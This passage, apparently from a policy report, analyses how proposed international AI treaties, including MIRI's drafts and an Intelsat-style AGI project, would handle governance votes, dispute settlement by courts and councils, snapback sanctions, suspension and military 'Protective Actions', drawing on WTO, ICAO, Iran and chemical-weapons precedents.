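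China could join as an ordinary member and buy shares. Even if it bought the entire 23%, and every country in good standing voted with it, they would have only 33% of the votes. That is just short of the third needed to block a major decision, so the founders could always outvote everyone else if they stayed united. China would have to give up independent frontier training for AI research in exchange for this permanent minority position. It would probably refuse, because it has leading AI companies of its own. Forethought lists a race or conflict with China among the project's risks.

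The fourth premise depends on the founders' test that the draft treaty leaves out. Even with that test, the founders, not the countries outside, would hold the influence. India, with more than a sixth of the world's population, would receive about 1% of the equity if in good standing, roughly half the average for a founder other than the United States. The project would also decide whether India remained in good standing. A country that lost this status would lose its share of the profits and its access to AI-related trade.

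Forethought answers that outsiders would do better than under a purely American project, because they would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. This is a reasonable argument for accepting the offer if the only alternative is American control. But the promise depends on the members' willingness to keep it, and outsiders would have almost no vote on whether the members had broken it.

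The proposal also copies Intelsat's promise to renegotiate, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Europe could use that promise in the 1970s because its technology was catching up and the United States still wanted its cooperation. If AGI gives its owners a growing lead, countries outside the project may have much less to bargain with when talks begin.

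## Courts and arbitrators: binding rulings by a third party

Governments on an executive council vote according to their alliances as well as the evidence. A government that wants outsiders to decide a dispute can turn to adjudication, in which a court or tribunal makes a binding decision under legal rules. In arbitration, each side typically names one or two of the arbitrators, and a neutral arbitrator presides.

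### What a binding ruling needs

In 1862 a private shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama*, a warship for the Confederacy in the American Civil War, and the British government failed to stop it from sailing. The ship captured more than sixty northern merchant vessels. After the war the United States demanded compensation, and in 1871 the two governments agreed by treaty to send the claims to five arbitrators, named by the United States, Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Brazil. The treaty also told the arbitrators to apply the rule that a neutral government must use "due diligence" to stop private parties from fitting out warships. The arbitrators awarded $15.5 million in 1872, and Britain paid.

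Arbitration worked here because both governments had consented and given the arbitrators a text to apply. The evidence, such as the American consul's warnings about the ship, could be made public. Both sides could also wait, because the war was over and money could make up for much of the loss. A government accused of letting a company train a forbidden model would face much the same legal question as Britain, but the evidence might be secret, and compensation would not get rid of a dangerous model.

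Many treaties have no procedure for resolving disputes. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions* (2007), and found that only about half had any such provision. *Dispute resolution provisions* (Koremenos, 2016), a chapter of a book covering 234 agreements, reported the same proportion.

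Koremenos argues that whether a treaty has a dispute provision depends on the problem it tries to solve. Such provisions are more common where governments have strong reasons to cheat, are unsure how the agreement will turn out, or may later be tempted to break their promises. Where nobody gains by breaking the rules, as with many shared technical standards, a dispute procedure adds little. A treaty limiting AI training would face all three difficulties, so on this account it should have a dispute provision. But the count includes every kind of provision, even a bare promise to negotiate.

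### The World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, came close to being a compulsory court for governments. If 60 days of talks fail, a member can demand a panel, usually of three trade specialists, which hears both sides and issues a report. Under the earlier trade agreement, GATT, the losing government could block a panel's report. The WTO's founders reversed this rule, so a report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

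Either side could appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, where three of the seven judges heard each case. If the loser did not comply within a reasonable time, the winner could ask for permission to retaliate, normally by raising tariffs. Arbitrators capped the retaliation, usually at the value of the trade lost. In 2019 they allowed the United States about $7.5 billion a year in retaliation against the European Union over subsidies to Airbus, and in 2020 they allowed the EU about $4 billion against the United States over aid to Boeing.

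The Appellate Body stopped working because members appointed its judges by consensus, which allowed the United States to block every new appointment from 2017. American officials argued that the judges had invented obligations members never accepted, treated their own earlier rulings as precedent and missed their 90-day deadline. By 11 December 2019 only one judge was left, two short of the number needed to hear an appeal.

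WTO panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can appeal to the WTO's appeals body, which has no judges, and the panel's report then has no legal effect. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a panel ruled for the EU in a dispute over Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. The WTO's founders prevented any single government from vetoing a ruling but let any one of them block the appointment of judges. Drafters of an AI tribunal's rules could avoid this problem by letting a majority of governments appoint judges, or by keeping each judge in office until a successor arrives.

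Some WTO members rebuilt the appeal stage among themselves. Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which began in April 2020, they promise in advance to send appeals in disputes with each other to three arbitrators from a pool of ten. The more than fifty participants, counting EU countries separately, include China, Japan and Britain. In July 2025 the arbitrators ruled largely for the EU in a complaint that Chinese courts were stopping patent holders from suing abroad. The United States has not joined, so neither it nor China can use the arrangement against the other. States could create an AI court in the same way without waiting for a reluctant power, but the court would not cover that power, whose laboratories might be the ones that worry them most.

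### The aviation council as judge

At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, governments judge disputes between members. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, lets a member bring a disagreement about the treaty to a Council of 36 governments if negotiation cannot settle it. Council members may not vote in their own disputes. Either side can appeal to the International Court of Justice, or to an arbitral tribunal if both agree on one.

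On 5 June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates cut relations with Qatar and closed their airspace to its aircraft. They accused Qatar of breaking regional agreements. According to the case note *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (2021), these included commitments on terrorism and non-interference. In October Qatar complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The four states replied that the real dispute was about the regional agreements, which the Council had no power to judge, and that closing their airspace was a lawful response to Qatar's breaches.

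In June 2018 the Council rejected these objections by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. It voted by secret ballot, held no deliberations and gave no reasons, although its own rules required them. The four states appealed, arguing among other things that the Council had required a majority of all 36 members (19 votes) to uphold an objection, when a majority of the 33 who could vote (17 votes) should have been enough. The difference could not have changed the result, since only four members supported the objections.

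The Court unanimously dismissed the appeal in July 2020. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020), the Council can decide a disagreement about the convention even if it is part of a wider dispute, and a respondent cannot remove that power by raising a defence that involves other areas of law. The Court added that the Council is not a judicial institution in the proper sense, because its members represent governments. It also advised the Council to give reasons for its decisions in future. One judge voted to dismiss the appeal but objected, in a declaration published by the ICJ (2020), that states had in principle not consented to the Council "adjudicating matters unrelated to civil aviation".

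Applied to AI, the Court's main ruling would mean that a state accused of illegal training could not avoid a tribunal merely by arguing that it was responding to illegal export controls. But the case took 32 months just to establish that the Council could hear it. The four states ended the blockade by a political agreement in January 2021, before the Council had decided whether closing the airspace was legal.

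The Council first decided the substance of a dispute on 12 May 2025, according to ICAO. The case concerned Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought the complaint against Russia in March 2022. According to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025), Russia left the proceedings in June 2024, denying that the Council had jurisdiction. The Council continued without it and found by a large majority that Russia had broken Article 3 bis, which forbids the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

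The two countries then asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate over reparation, and to supervise the talks itself. The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) explains that they wanted the talks to follow timelines and be held in good faith. Even after a ruling, they needed Russia to take part in negotiations.

Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) on 18 September 2025. It challenged the decision "on all grounds" (AP, 2025), and its foreign ministry said that appealing did not mean recognising any of the Council's acts in the matter (RBC-Ukraine, 2025). According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia argues first that the convention does not apply in armed conflict, so the Council had no jurisdiction. Failing that, it disputes the standard of proof, the handling of evidence, the attribution of the attack to Russia and the extent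 of the Council's powers. Iran had also appealed against a Council decision in April 2025, in a case against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom (ICJ, 2025).

Russia's first argument rests on Article 89, which preserves members' "freedom of action" in case of war. The Council answered that a state's military operations do not violate Article 3 bis if they comply with the UN Charter or with the law of armed conflict, which gives a state no general permission to shoot at airliners. The claim about jurisdiction looks weak after the Qatar judgment, because interpreting Article 89 is part of interpreting the convention, which is the Council's job.

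Pezzano (2026), in *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, goes further and argues that a state that started a war of aggression cannot use the clause at all. He reasons that an aggressor may not suspend a treaty for its own benefit because of a war it caused, and that Article 89 has much the same effect as suspension. He concedes that the argument is hard to apply to MH17, because no authoritative body has found that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

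Whether the limits on training survive a conflict would be a pressing question in an AI treaty that allows force as a last resort, as both MIRI drafts do. If such a treaty also had a broad war clause, a state could bomb a rival's data centre and then claim that the fighting had freed it from the limits. Drafters who want the limits to survive should say so in the text.

### Consent in advance, and how states exclude security

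States can consent in advance to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction by including a compromissory clause in a treaty, which lets any party take another to the Court over that treaty. A state can also make a general declaration that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction in legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. More than seventy states have made such declarations, but Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with one in force. A case between the United States and China over AI would therefore normally need a clause in their AI treaty or a special agreement.

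Governments that accept a court's jurisdiction often exclude the disputes they care about most. The United States accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946 but, at Senator Tom Connally's suggestion, reserved the right to decide for itself which matters were domestic and therefore exempt. It withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels there.

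In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued Britain for failing to pursue nuclear disarmament. The Court dismissed the case two years later because it found that no dispute had existed at the time of filing. Britain then amended its declaration to exclude cases about nuclear weapons unless the four other nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also took part. A government could exclude AI in similar words. Such an exclusion would not cancel a court clause in an AI treaty, but it would stop other states from getting around the treaty by suing under that government's general declaration.

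The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes adjudication compulsory for many disputes but lets each party exclude military activities, which China did in 2006. When the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea, China refused to take part. In 2016 the arbitrators held that they could rule on China's artificial islands because China had described their purpose as civilian. With an exclusion for military AI, a government could similarly avoid a ruling on a data centre by calling it military, but this would make other governments more suspicious of the site.

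### What the AI texts oblige a party to accept

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence.

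Article 29 of the Council of Europe's convention requires parties in a dispute to seek a settlement by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. They may use the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the member governments, which can help them reach a friendly settlement and recommend how to interpret the text. The convention does not require any party to accept a ruling. EU countries apply EU rules to each other on matters the convention covers, so a dispute between France and Germany, for example, would probably go to the EU's court.

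The convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. If the other four ratifications arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

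*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a far stricter treaty with a similarly mild dispute clause. It would ban AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, the same figure as the MIRI limit on training. Parties in a dispute must consult each other to try to settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Parties must also report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves. The draft leaves an enforcement agency to later negotiations.

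The MIRI drafts go further by requiring the suspected party to reply within days and allowing the executive council to step in. According to the drafters' commentary on the If Anyone Builds It website, the council's role follows Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a council offer its help, call on the parties to start a procedure of their choice and recommend a time limit. The commentary mentions the International Court of Justice only to say that parties are "encouraged" to refer cases there. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, both sides must consent to such a referral. Under the drafts, the council can also recommend remedies and take a serious case to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

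| Text | What a party must do | Who else can act | Can one party take another to court without fresh consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Seek a settlement by peaceful means | Conference of the Parties, which can help and recommend | No |
| Miotti's draft | Consult with a view to a settlement | Security Council, after a report of a suspected project | No |
| MIRI drafts | Answer a concern within five days | Executive council, which can help and recommend remedies | No |
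| Chicago Convention, for comparison | Negotiate, then accept the ICAO Council's decision or appeal | ICAO Council, then the International Court of Justice | Yes |

The aviation treaty, more than eighty years old, therefore binds its parties to more than any of these AI texts would. The MIRI drafts are the most surprising case because they authorise force against a data centre but don't oblige anyone to let a judge decide whether the data centre broke the rules. This may be deliberate, since the drafters want governments to act within days and doubt that the great powers would join an agreement they could not control.

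### The case for an AI tribunal

A stronger AI treaty could set up a standing tribunal and require every party to accept its jurisdiction on joining. The main argument for a tribunal is that it would be more neutral. An accused government and its accuser will each read the rules in their own favour, and council members will be tempted to side with their allies, but judges who serve long terms and take no instructions have less reason to favour either side. Governments would still choose the judges, however, and the United States and China would fight over every nominee. On a panel of three with one American and one Chinese judge, the third would face as much pressure as a lone neutral country on the report draft's council, while a court of fifteen would spread that pressure across more judges.

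Another advantage of a specialised tribunal is that it could include engineers. Many disputes would depend on technical questions that few judges of a general court could answer without help, such as whether a company's computing was training a model or merely using one. But a treaty can provide technical help without creating a new court. Under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 between India and Pakistan, a neutral engineer decides technical differences about dams and a court of arbitration decides legal disputes. When the two governments disagreed about who should hear a dispute over two dams, the World Bank appointed both an engineer and a court in 2022, and India refused to appear before the court. An AI treaty that divides the work in this way should name somebody to decide which body hears a case.

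One argument for binding rulings is consistency, because the same questions are likely to recur. Under the MIRI drafts, for example, inspectors would have to decide whether a heavily altered old model counts as a new one, for which the limit is ten times higher. If they decided this one way in Brazil and the other way in China, the treaty would in effect have two limits. A reasoned ruling would settle the point for later cases and let companies plan. But the United States turned against the Appellate Body partly because its judges followed their own precedents, and a ruling about training methods might be out of date in two years. A treaty could address both concerns by letting a large majority of the parties replace a ruling's interpretation for future cases.

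If these premises hold, they justify a tribunal for disputes about what a treaty means. They give much less support for having it settle policy disputes, unless the treaty sets a standard for the judges to apply, such as a limit on how capable permitted models can be.

### Secrecy, speed and security

A government may refuse to show the evidence that a tribunal needs. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, Britain withheld naval orders because they were secret, and the International Court of Justice declined to hold this against it. An AI case could depend on satellite intelligence, model weights or a spy's report. Judges could examine such material in private. In the WTO cases over Airbus and Boeing, panels let only a few approved people read the most sensitive business information, and only at secure sites.

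Closed evidence works better for protecting a company's trade secrets than for protecting intelligence. A government that cannot see the details of an accusation cannot point out an innocent explanation, and it will easily dismiss a ruling against it. A tribunal could reduce the problem by using secret material only to decide where to send inspectors, then basing its ruling on what they found. That would fail if the accused government moved or erased the evidence before the inspectors arrived.

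Speed is a more serious difficulty. The Court can issue interim orders, called provisional measures, to prevent irreparable harm while a case continues. It ruled in 2001 that these orders are binding. In 1999 it issued one about a day after Germany applied to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, but Arizona executed him the same day. In 2022 the Court took 18 days to order Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and Russia did not obey.

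| Procedure | Time |
|---|---|
| Interim order in the LaGrand case | about 1 day |
| Forbidden training run on 10,000 H100 chips | 2.9 days |
| Interim order in Ukraine's case against Russia | 18 days |
| Final ruling on jurisdiction in the Qatar airspace case | 32 months |
| ICAO Council's vote on MH17, from the complaint | 38 months |
| South China Sea award, from the start of the case | 42 months |

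An AI tribunal could keep a judge on call who could order a pause to a suspicious training run within hours. One model is the special division of the Court of Arbitration for Sport at each Olympic Games, which aims to decide cases within 24 hours. Athletes must accept its jurisdiction to compete, and organisers can keep a banned athlete out of the race. Physically stopping a government's computers would be harder, but a duty to obey a short pause would at least make continued training a clear breach. Final rulings would still be slow, so they would mainly help with rules that stay in use for years.

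Governments also object that no outsider should judge their national security. WTO rules allow a member to take action it considers necessary for its essential security in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a panel ruled that it could review whether those circumstances existed, though it accepted Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian trade. In 2022 panels rejected the same defence for American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States insisted that only it could judge its own security and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear appeals.

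The American position has already affected AI. In December 2022 China complained to the WTO about US export controls on advanced chips. The United States agreed to talk but said that WTO dispute settlement could not resolve matters of national security. An AI treaty could copy the 2019 panel's approach. Judges would decide whether an emergency existed, but would largely let the government, acting in good faith, decide what its security required. But governments would sign a treaty against superintelligence mainly for security reasons, so even a modest exception could prevent the tribunal from deciding most cases. A safer treaty would list the protected matters, such as the content of military models, and let the tribunal rule on the amount of computation.

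A government can also refuse to take part, as the United States did in the later stages of Nicaragua's case and Russia did at ICAO. The International Court of Justice may still rule if it has jurisdiction and finds the claim well founded, and the arbitrators in the South China Sea case also ruled with one side absent. But the facts are harder to establish, since judges must test the evidence without the absent side's help, and an absent government is unlikely to comply. A ruling may still help other countries decide how to treat that government, as an unenforced finding by a council would.

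Even with these limits, a tribunal to rule on what an agreement's terms mean, with a duty judge who can order short pauses, seems more useful than the clauses drafters have written so far. It could not replace inspectors or stop a determined great power from ignoring its rulings.

### When the agency itself is a party

An AI agency could get into disputes of its own. A government might accuse its inspectors of leaking a model's weights, or the agency might accuse a host country of withholding visas. Since 2022, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has been studying disputes involving international organisations. Its special rapporteur on the topic, August Reinisch, drew on answers from governments and organisations for his *Second report on the settlement of disputes* (2024). He found that disputes between two organisations are very rare. Disputes with states are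 more common and often concern an organisation's headquarters or its privileges and immunities.

International organisations also have disputes under national law, for instance with suppliers and landlords. In 2023 the Commission dropped the word "international" from the topic's title to include these disputes. Most of the governments that commented agreed, and only China wanted to keep the work to international disputes. The main difficulty is that international organisations are generally immune from being sued in national courts. If an organisation's AI inspector leaked a company's secrets, the company might have nowhere to claim compensation without some other remedy.

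The International Court of Justice could settle only some of these disputes, because companies and international organisations cannot be parties to contentious cases there. An authorised UN body can ask the Court for an advisory opinion, which is normally not binding. But under the UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities, the UN and a member state must accept the Court's opinion as decisive in a dispute between them about the convention. An AI treaty could include the same rule if the UN General Assembly authorised the new agency to request opinions.

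The Chemical Weapons Convention offers an even closer precedent for handling leaks. It provides for a special commission to consider breaches of confidentiality that involve both a member state and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. An AI agency would need something similar from its first inspection, with a way for the company that owns the AI model to bring a claim.

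## Enforcement and withdrawal: what happens when a party does not accept the outcome

A state may keep breaking a treaty even after a council or court rules against it. The other parties may then punish it together, for example through UN sanctions (collective enforcement), or one of them may act alone, which international lawyers call self-help. Trade retaliation under WTO rules is a mild form of self-help that requires permission, and bombing a data centre would be an extreme form. The accused state may also leave the treaty. Its freedom to leave limits the other remedies, because a government that would lose little by withdrawing will not accept a penalty that would harm it more.

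### When cheating does not pay

A government that weighs only costs and benefits has no reason to cheat if

p × d × S > G,

where p is the chance that the others detect the cheating, d is the chance that they then act, S is the penalty and G is the gain. Suppose inspectors would catch four violations out of five (p = 0.8), but the other parties would act on only a quarter of those they caught (d = 0.25). The expected penalty is then 0.8 × 0.25 × S, or 0.2S, so the penalty must exceed five times the gain.

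| Chance of detection (p) | Chance of action (d) | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

In the worked case, perfect inspections would reduce the required penalty only from five times the gain to four times. Doubling d, the chance of action, would reduce it from five times to two and a half. Better sensors raise p, but d depends on voting rules, alliances and how much loss the punishers are willing to accept.

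The condition also assumes that honest states are never punished. If the other states would wrongly accuse an honest state 10% of the time, and act on a quarter of those accusations too, then cheating raises a state's chance of being accused from 10% to 80%, but its chance of being punished only from 2.5% to 20%. To deter cheating, the penalty must then exceed 5.7 times the gain.

A harder problem arises if a government thinks the gain is decisive, meaning that the first country to build a far more capable AI could dictate terms to the rest. G is then enormous, and S may shrink because a country that powerful might be able to stop others from punishing it. No trade embargo would make S five times as large as G.

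Scher and colleagues respond that the incentives to defect are illusory because nobody wins a race to superintelligence. A government that agreed would need few threats to make it comply. Enforcement matters for governments that disagree, and the report draft acknowledges that leaders may one day weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

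To deter a government that thinks this way, the others have to stop the project before it succeeds. A cheater then loses the gain as well as paying the penalty, and the condition becomes

p × d × S > (1 − p × d) × G.

In the worked example, this reduces the required penalty only from five times the gain to four times, because four in five violations still go unpunished. If p × d were 0.9, a penalty of one ninth of the gain would be enough.

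One way to get closer to that figure is to make enforcement automatic. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) compare this to income tax. An employer withholds payroll tax before paying the worker, while a tax office collects unpaid tax afterwards. Similarly, chip licences and built-in limits on computation would block a forbidden training run in advance, while fines and seizures come later. Blocking raises d because nobody has to decide to punish. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the necessary hardware changes are not ready to deploy.

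### How snapback turned the veto around

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 made a penalty automatic by legal means. Iran limited its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them without needing Russian or Chinese consent. The result was snapback, a rule in Security Council Resolution 2231 under which lifted sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. It worked in five steps:

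1. A participant in the deal that believed Iran was seriously failing to perform its commitments could notify the Council. The deal expected it to try a separate complaints procedure first, which took about five weeks.
2. The notification started a 30-day clock.
3. If no member proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one.
4. The Council voted. As usual, the resolution needed nine votes out of fifteen and no veto.
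5. If it failed, six earlier resolutions, with their sanctions, applied again when the 30 days ended.

A single veto can normally block new sanctions against an accused state. Under snapback, sanctions would return unless the state's allies could pass a resolution to stop them, and the accusers could veto that resolution. Russia accepted this in 2015 partly because the rule would expire after ten years, on 18 October 2025.

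The United States tried to use snapback to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members rejected the US claim that it was still a participant, and the Council's president took no action.

Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the rule expired. They offered a delay of up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The governments did not reach an agreement. On 19 September only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so no veto was needed, according to FDD's *UN Security Council Nixes Resolution to Halt Reimposition of Sanctions Against Iran* (2025). A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief for six months failed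 a week later, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

### Sanctions that two great powers do not recognise

Iran, Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned. They argue that the three European countries broke their own promises under the deal and did not properly complete its complaints procedure. They also say that Resolution 2231 expired in full on 18 October 2025. According to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work, the European view is that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have lapsed. China's envoy complained of "legal and procedural loopholes", according to Iran International's *Russia, China reject Iran sanctions at Security Council showdown*.

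The European case looks stronger on the text. Resolution 2231 made the trigger depend on what a participant "believes" to be significant non-performance, and the three countries were participants. The argument about expiry also assumes that the sanctions had not already returned in September, which is the point in dispute. If they had returned, they would not disappear in October. But although the resolution let sanctions return without the Council's agreement, it gave no court or official the job of ruling on whether a state had triggered snapback properly, so members still had to agree that the sanctions had returned.

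Council members spent much of the following year arguing about procedure. At the United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)* in 2026, Russia demanded a vote on whether the Council could hold a briefing on the sanctions. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), Slovenia had left a routine briefing out of the December 2025 programme because members disagreed, and several members then had to request it. Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* that the restored sanctions committee was still largely paralysed and had no chair in September 2026.

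The committee was also supposed to have a panel of experts to investigate violations. Secretary-General Guterres proposed members, but the Council never approved them. On 17 September 2026 eleven countries voted to extend the panel's mandate for a year, but Russia and China vetoed it (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The United States said it would now focus on appointing a committee chair and updating the list of sanctions targets (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). France is considering a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one several governments created after Russia ended the monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

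Snapback therefore stopped Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions, but they could still veto decisions about how those sanctions are supervised. Governments that accept the European reading can still freeze Iranian assets and stop arms sales. Iran's remaining partners are less likely to do so.

The sanctions have not brought Iran back into compliance either. Three days after the veto, the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV reported a bill to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). The head of a parliamentary commission told RIA Novosti that by late November Iran had several such bills ready and was awaiting a decision by its leadership. American and Israeli attacks in 2025 and a war in 2026 make it impossible to say how much of this the sanctions caused.

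An AI agreement could apply snapback to advanced chips, which would be simpler to withhold. A country's permission to import them would lapse 30 days after a complaint unless the executive council renewed it. Suppliers would only have to stop shipping, and the few companies that make the chips and the machines for producing them are easier to watch than a whole economy's trade. The accused country would still have the chips it already owned. If the council worked by consensus, any member could also cut off any other by complaining and then refusing to renew the permission. Drafters could require a finding by inspectors before a complaint starts the 30-day period, and they should name an official to certify that the period has begun.

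### Suspending Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its parties suspend a member's rights if it fails to correct a violation. In July 2020, after investigators blamed the Syrian air force for chemical attacks on Lataminah, the executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved and any others it still had. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the full membership voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the council and hold office in the organisation.

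Members needed a two-thirds majority of those voting to suspend Syria's rights, and Russia had no veto. But the penalty was small and came four years after the attacks. President Assad had already risked air strikes to use chemical weapons, so losing Syria's vote in The Hague was unlikely to change his mind. Members restored Syria's rights only after a new government began helping inspectors.

Suspension did have one sensible feature. Syria lost rights but kept its duties, including the duty to admit inspectors. Expulsion would have ended both.

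Suspending a member's voting rights could matter more in an AI body whose members vote on training limits. But it would fit the MIRI report draft badly, because at first only the United States and China would have votes, and either could block its own suspension.

### From extra monitoring to military force

Both MIRI drafts set out penalties in Article XI.3. After finding a violation, the executive council can require more monitoring or tighter restrictions on the offender's AI activities, and it can require the offender to give up AI hardware. The council has no force of its own to carry out these orders. It can also "call for" sanctions and recommend "Protective Actions", but both depend entirely on what governments choose to do.

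Article XII covers Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A single party may begin one without the council's recommendation if there is "credible evidence" that somebody is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The target can be a party, a state that never joined or a private group.

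Under the drafts, the action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical. The attacker may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action only afterwards.

The power is broader than it first appears. States should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first, but they need not do so in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Almost any serious case would qualify, since 10,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in 2.9 days.

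Under the definitions in both drafts, parties are to assume that any unauthorised development above the training limits aims at superintelligence. The limit for further training of an existing model is 10²³ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could reach in about six months at 40% of their peak speed. A university laboratory that spent half a year modifying an old model on that hardware would therefore legally count as trying to build superintelligence. Bombing it would surely be disproportionate, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether it was.

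### Is it lawful self-defence?

The drafts base Protective Actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, but many governments accept that a state may use force before it is attacked if an attack is imminent. The usual test comes from the American statesman Daniel Webster, who wrote after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Fewer governments accept force against a danger that may develop later. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Israel had called self-defence.

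Defenders of the drafts can argue that imminence should depend on the last chance to act. If nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed, the last chance would come in the final days of training, even if the harm came months later. This argument is serious, and some governments have made a similar one about terrorism. But it still requires an expected attack, and the danger MIRI describes is mainly an accident, in which a state loses control of a system it wanted to use. International law also has a plea of necessity for averting other grave dangers, but necessity does not excuse aggression.

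The argument is stronger between parties, who could be said to consent to such actions when they join. A state's consent can make foreign force on its territory lawful. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the union intervene in a member state over genocide or war crimes if its assembly decides to. It is less clear that a government can consent to a strike years in advance and remain bound if it objects at the time. The UN Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

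States that never joined have consented to nothing, so the claim that force is lawful is weakest against them.

The precedents in the report draft do not solve this problem. It cites Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used on Iran's centrifuges around 2010, and the air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that states do such things, but not that the law allows them to. MIRI also cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for explicitly legal military action, but Chapter VII gives that power to the Security Council collectively. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

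### Would the threat deter?

Scher and colleagues considered leaving force unmentioned, as similar agreements often do. They made it explicit because they think deterrence is central to the agreement and works better when everybody knows the consequences. An explicit article can also contain limits on the misuse of force. In the compliance condition, Article XII raises S, and it raises d by letting one determined state act when the council is deadlocked.

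The threat of attack deters a cheater only if it believes that somebody will detect its project in time, dare to attack it and succeed. A small country without nuclear weapons might believe this. The United States and China probably would not believe it of each other, because an air strike on either's territory could start a nuclear war. Cyber sabotage is more credible, but it may only delay a project whose owner has copies of the model elsewhere. The threat would therefore be weakest against the two countries with the most advanced companies, and it would give other countries a reason to want nuclear weapons.

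Strikes on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. But after the attack on its Osirak reactor, Iraq moved to a larger, secret weapons programme. The strikes of June 2025 damaged Iranian plants but also left inspectors unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium. By September 2026 the later war had reached a stalemate after more than six months, according to the Associated Press.

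A government might also strike an innocent site by mistake, and high stakes make this more likely. Suppose it thinks that letting a superintelligence project succeed would be 1,000 times as bad as bombing an innocent site. By its own reasoning, it should strike whenever the chance that the project is real exceeds about 0.1%. The "credible evidence" standard sets no minimum probability, so a government that sincerely shared MIRI's fears could justify an attack on very little evidence.

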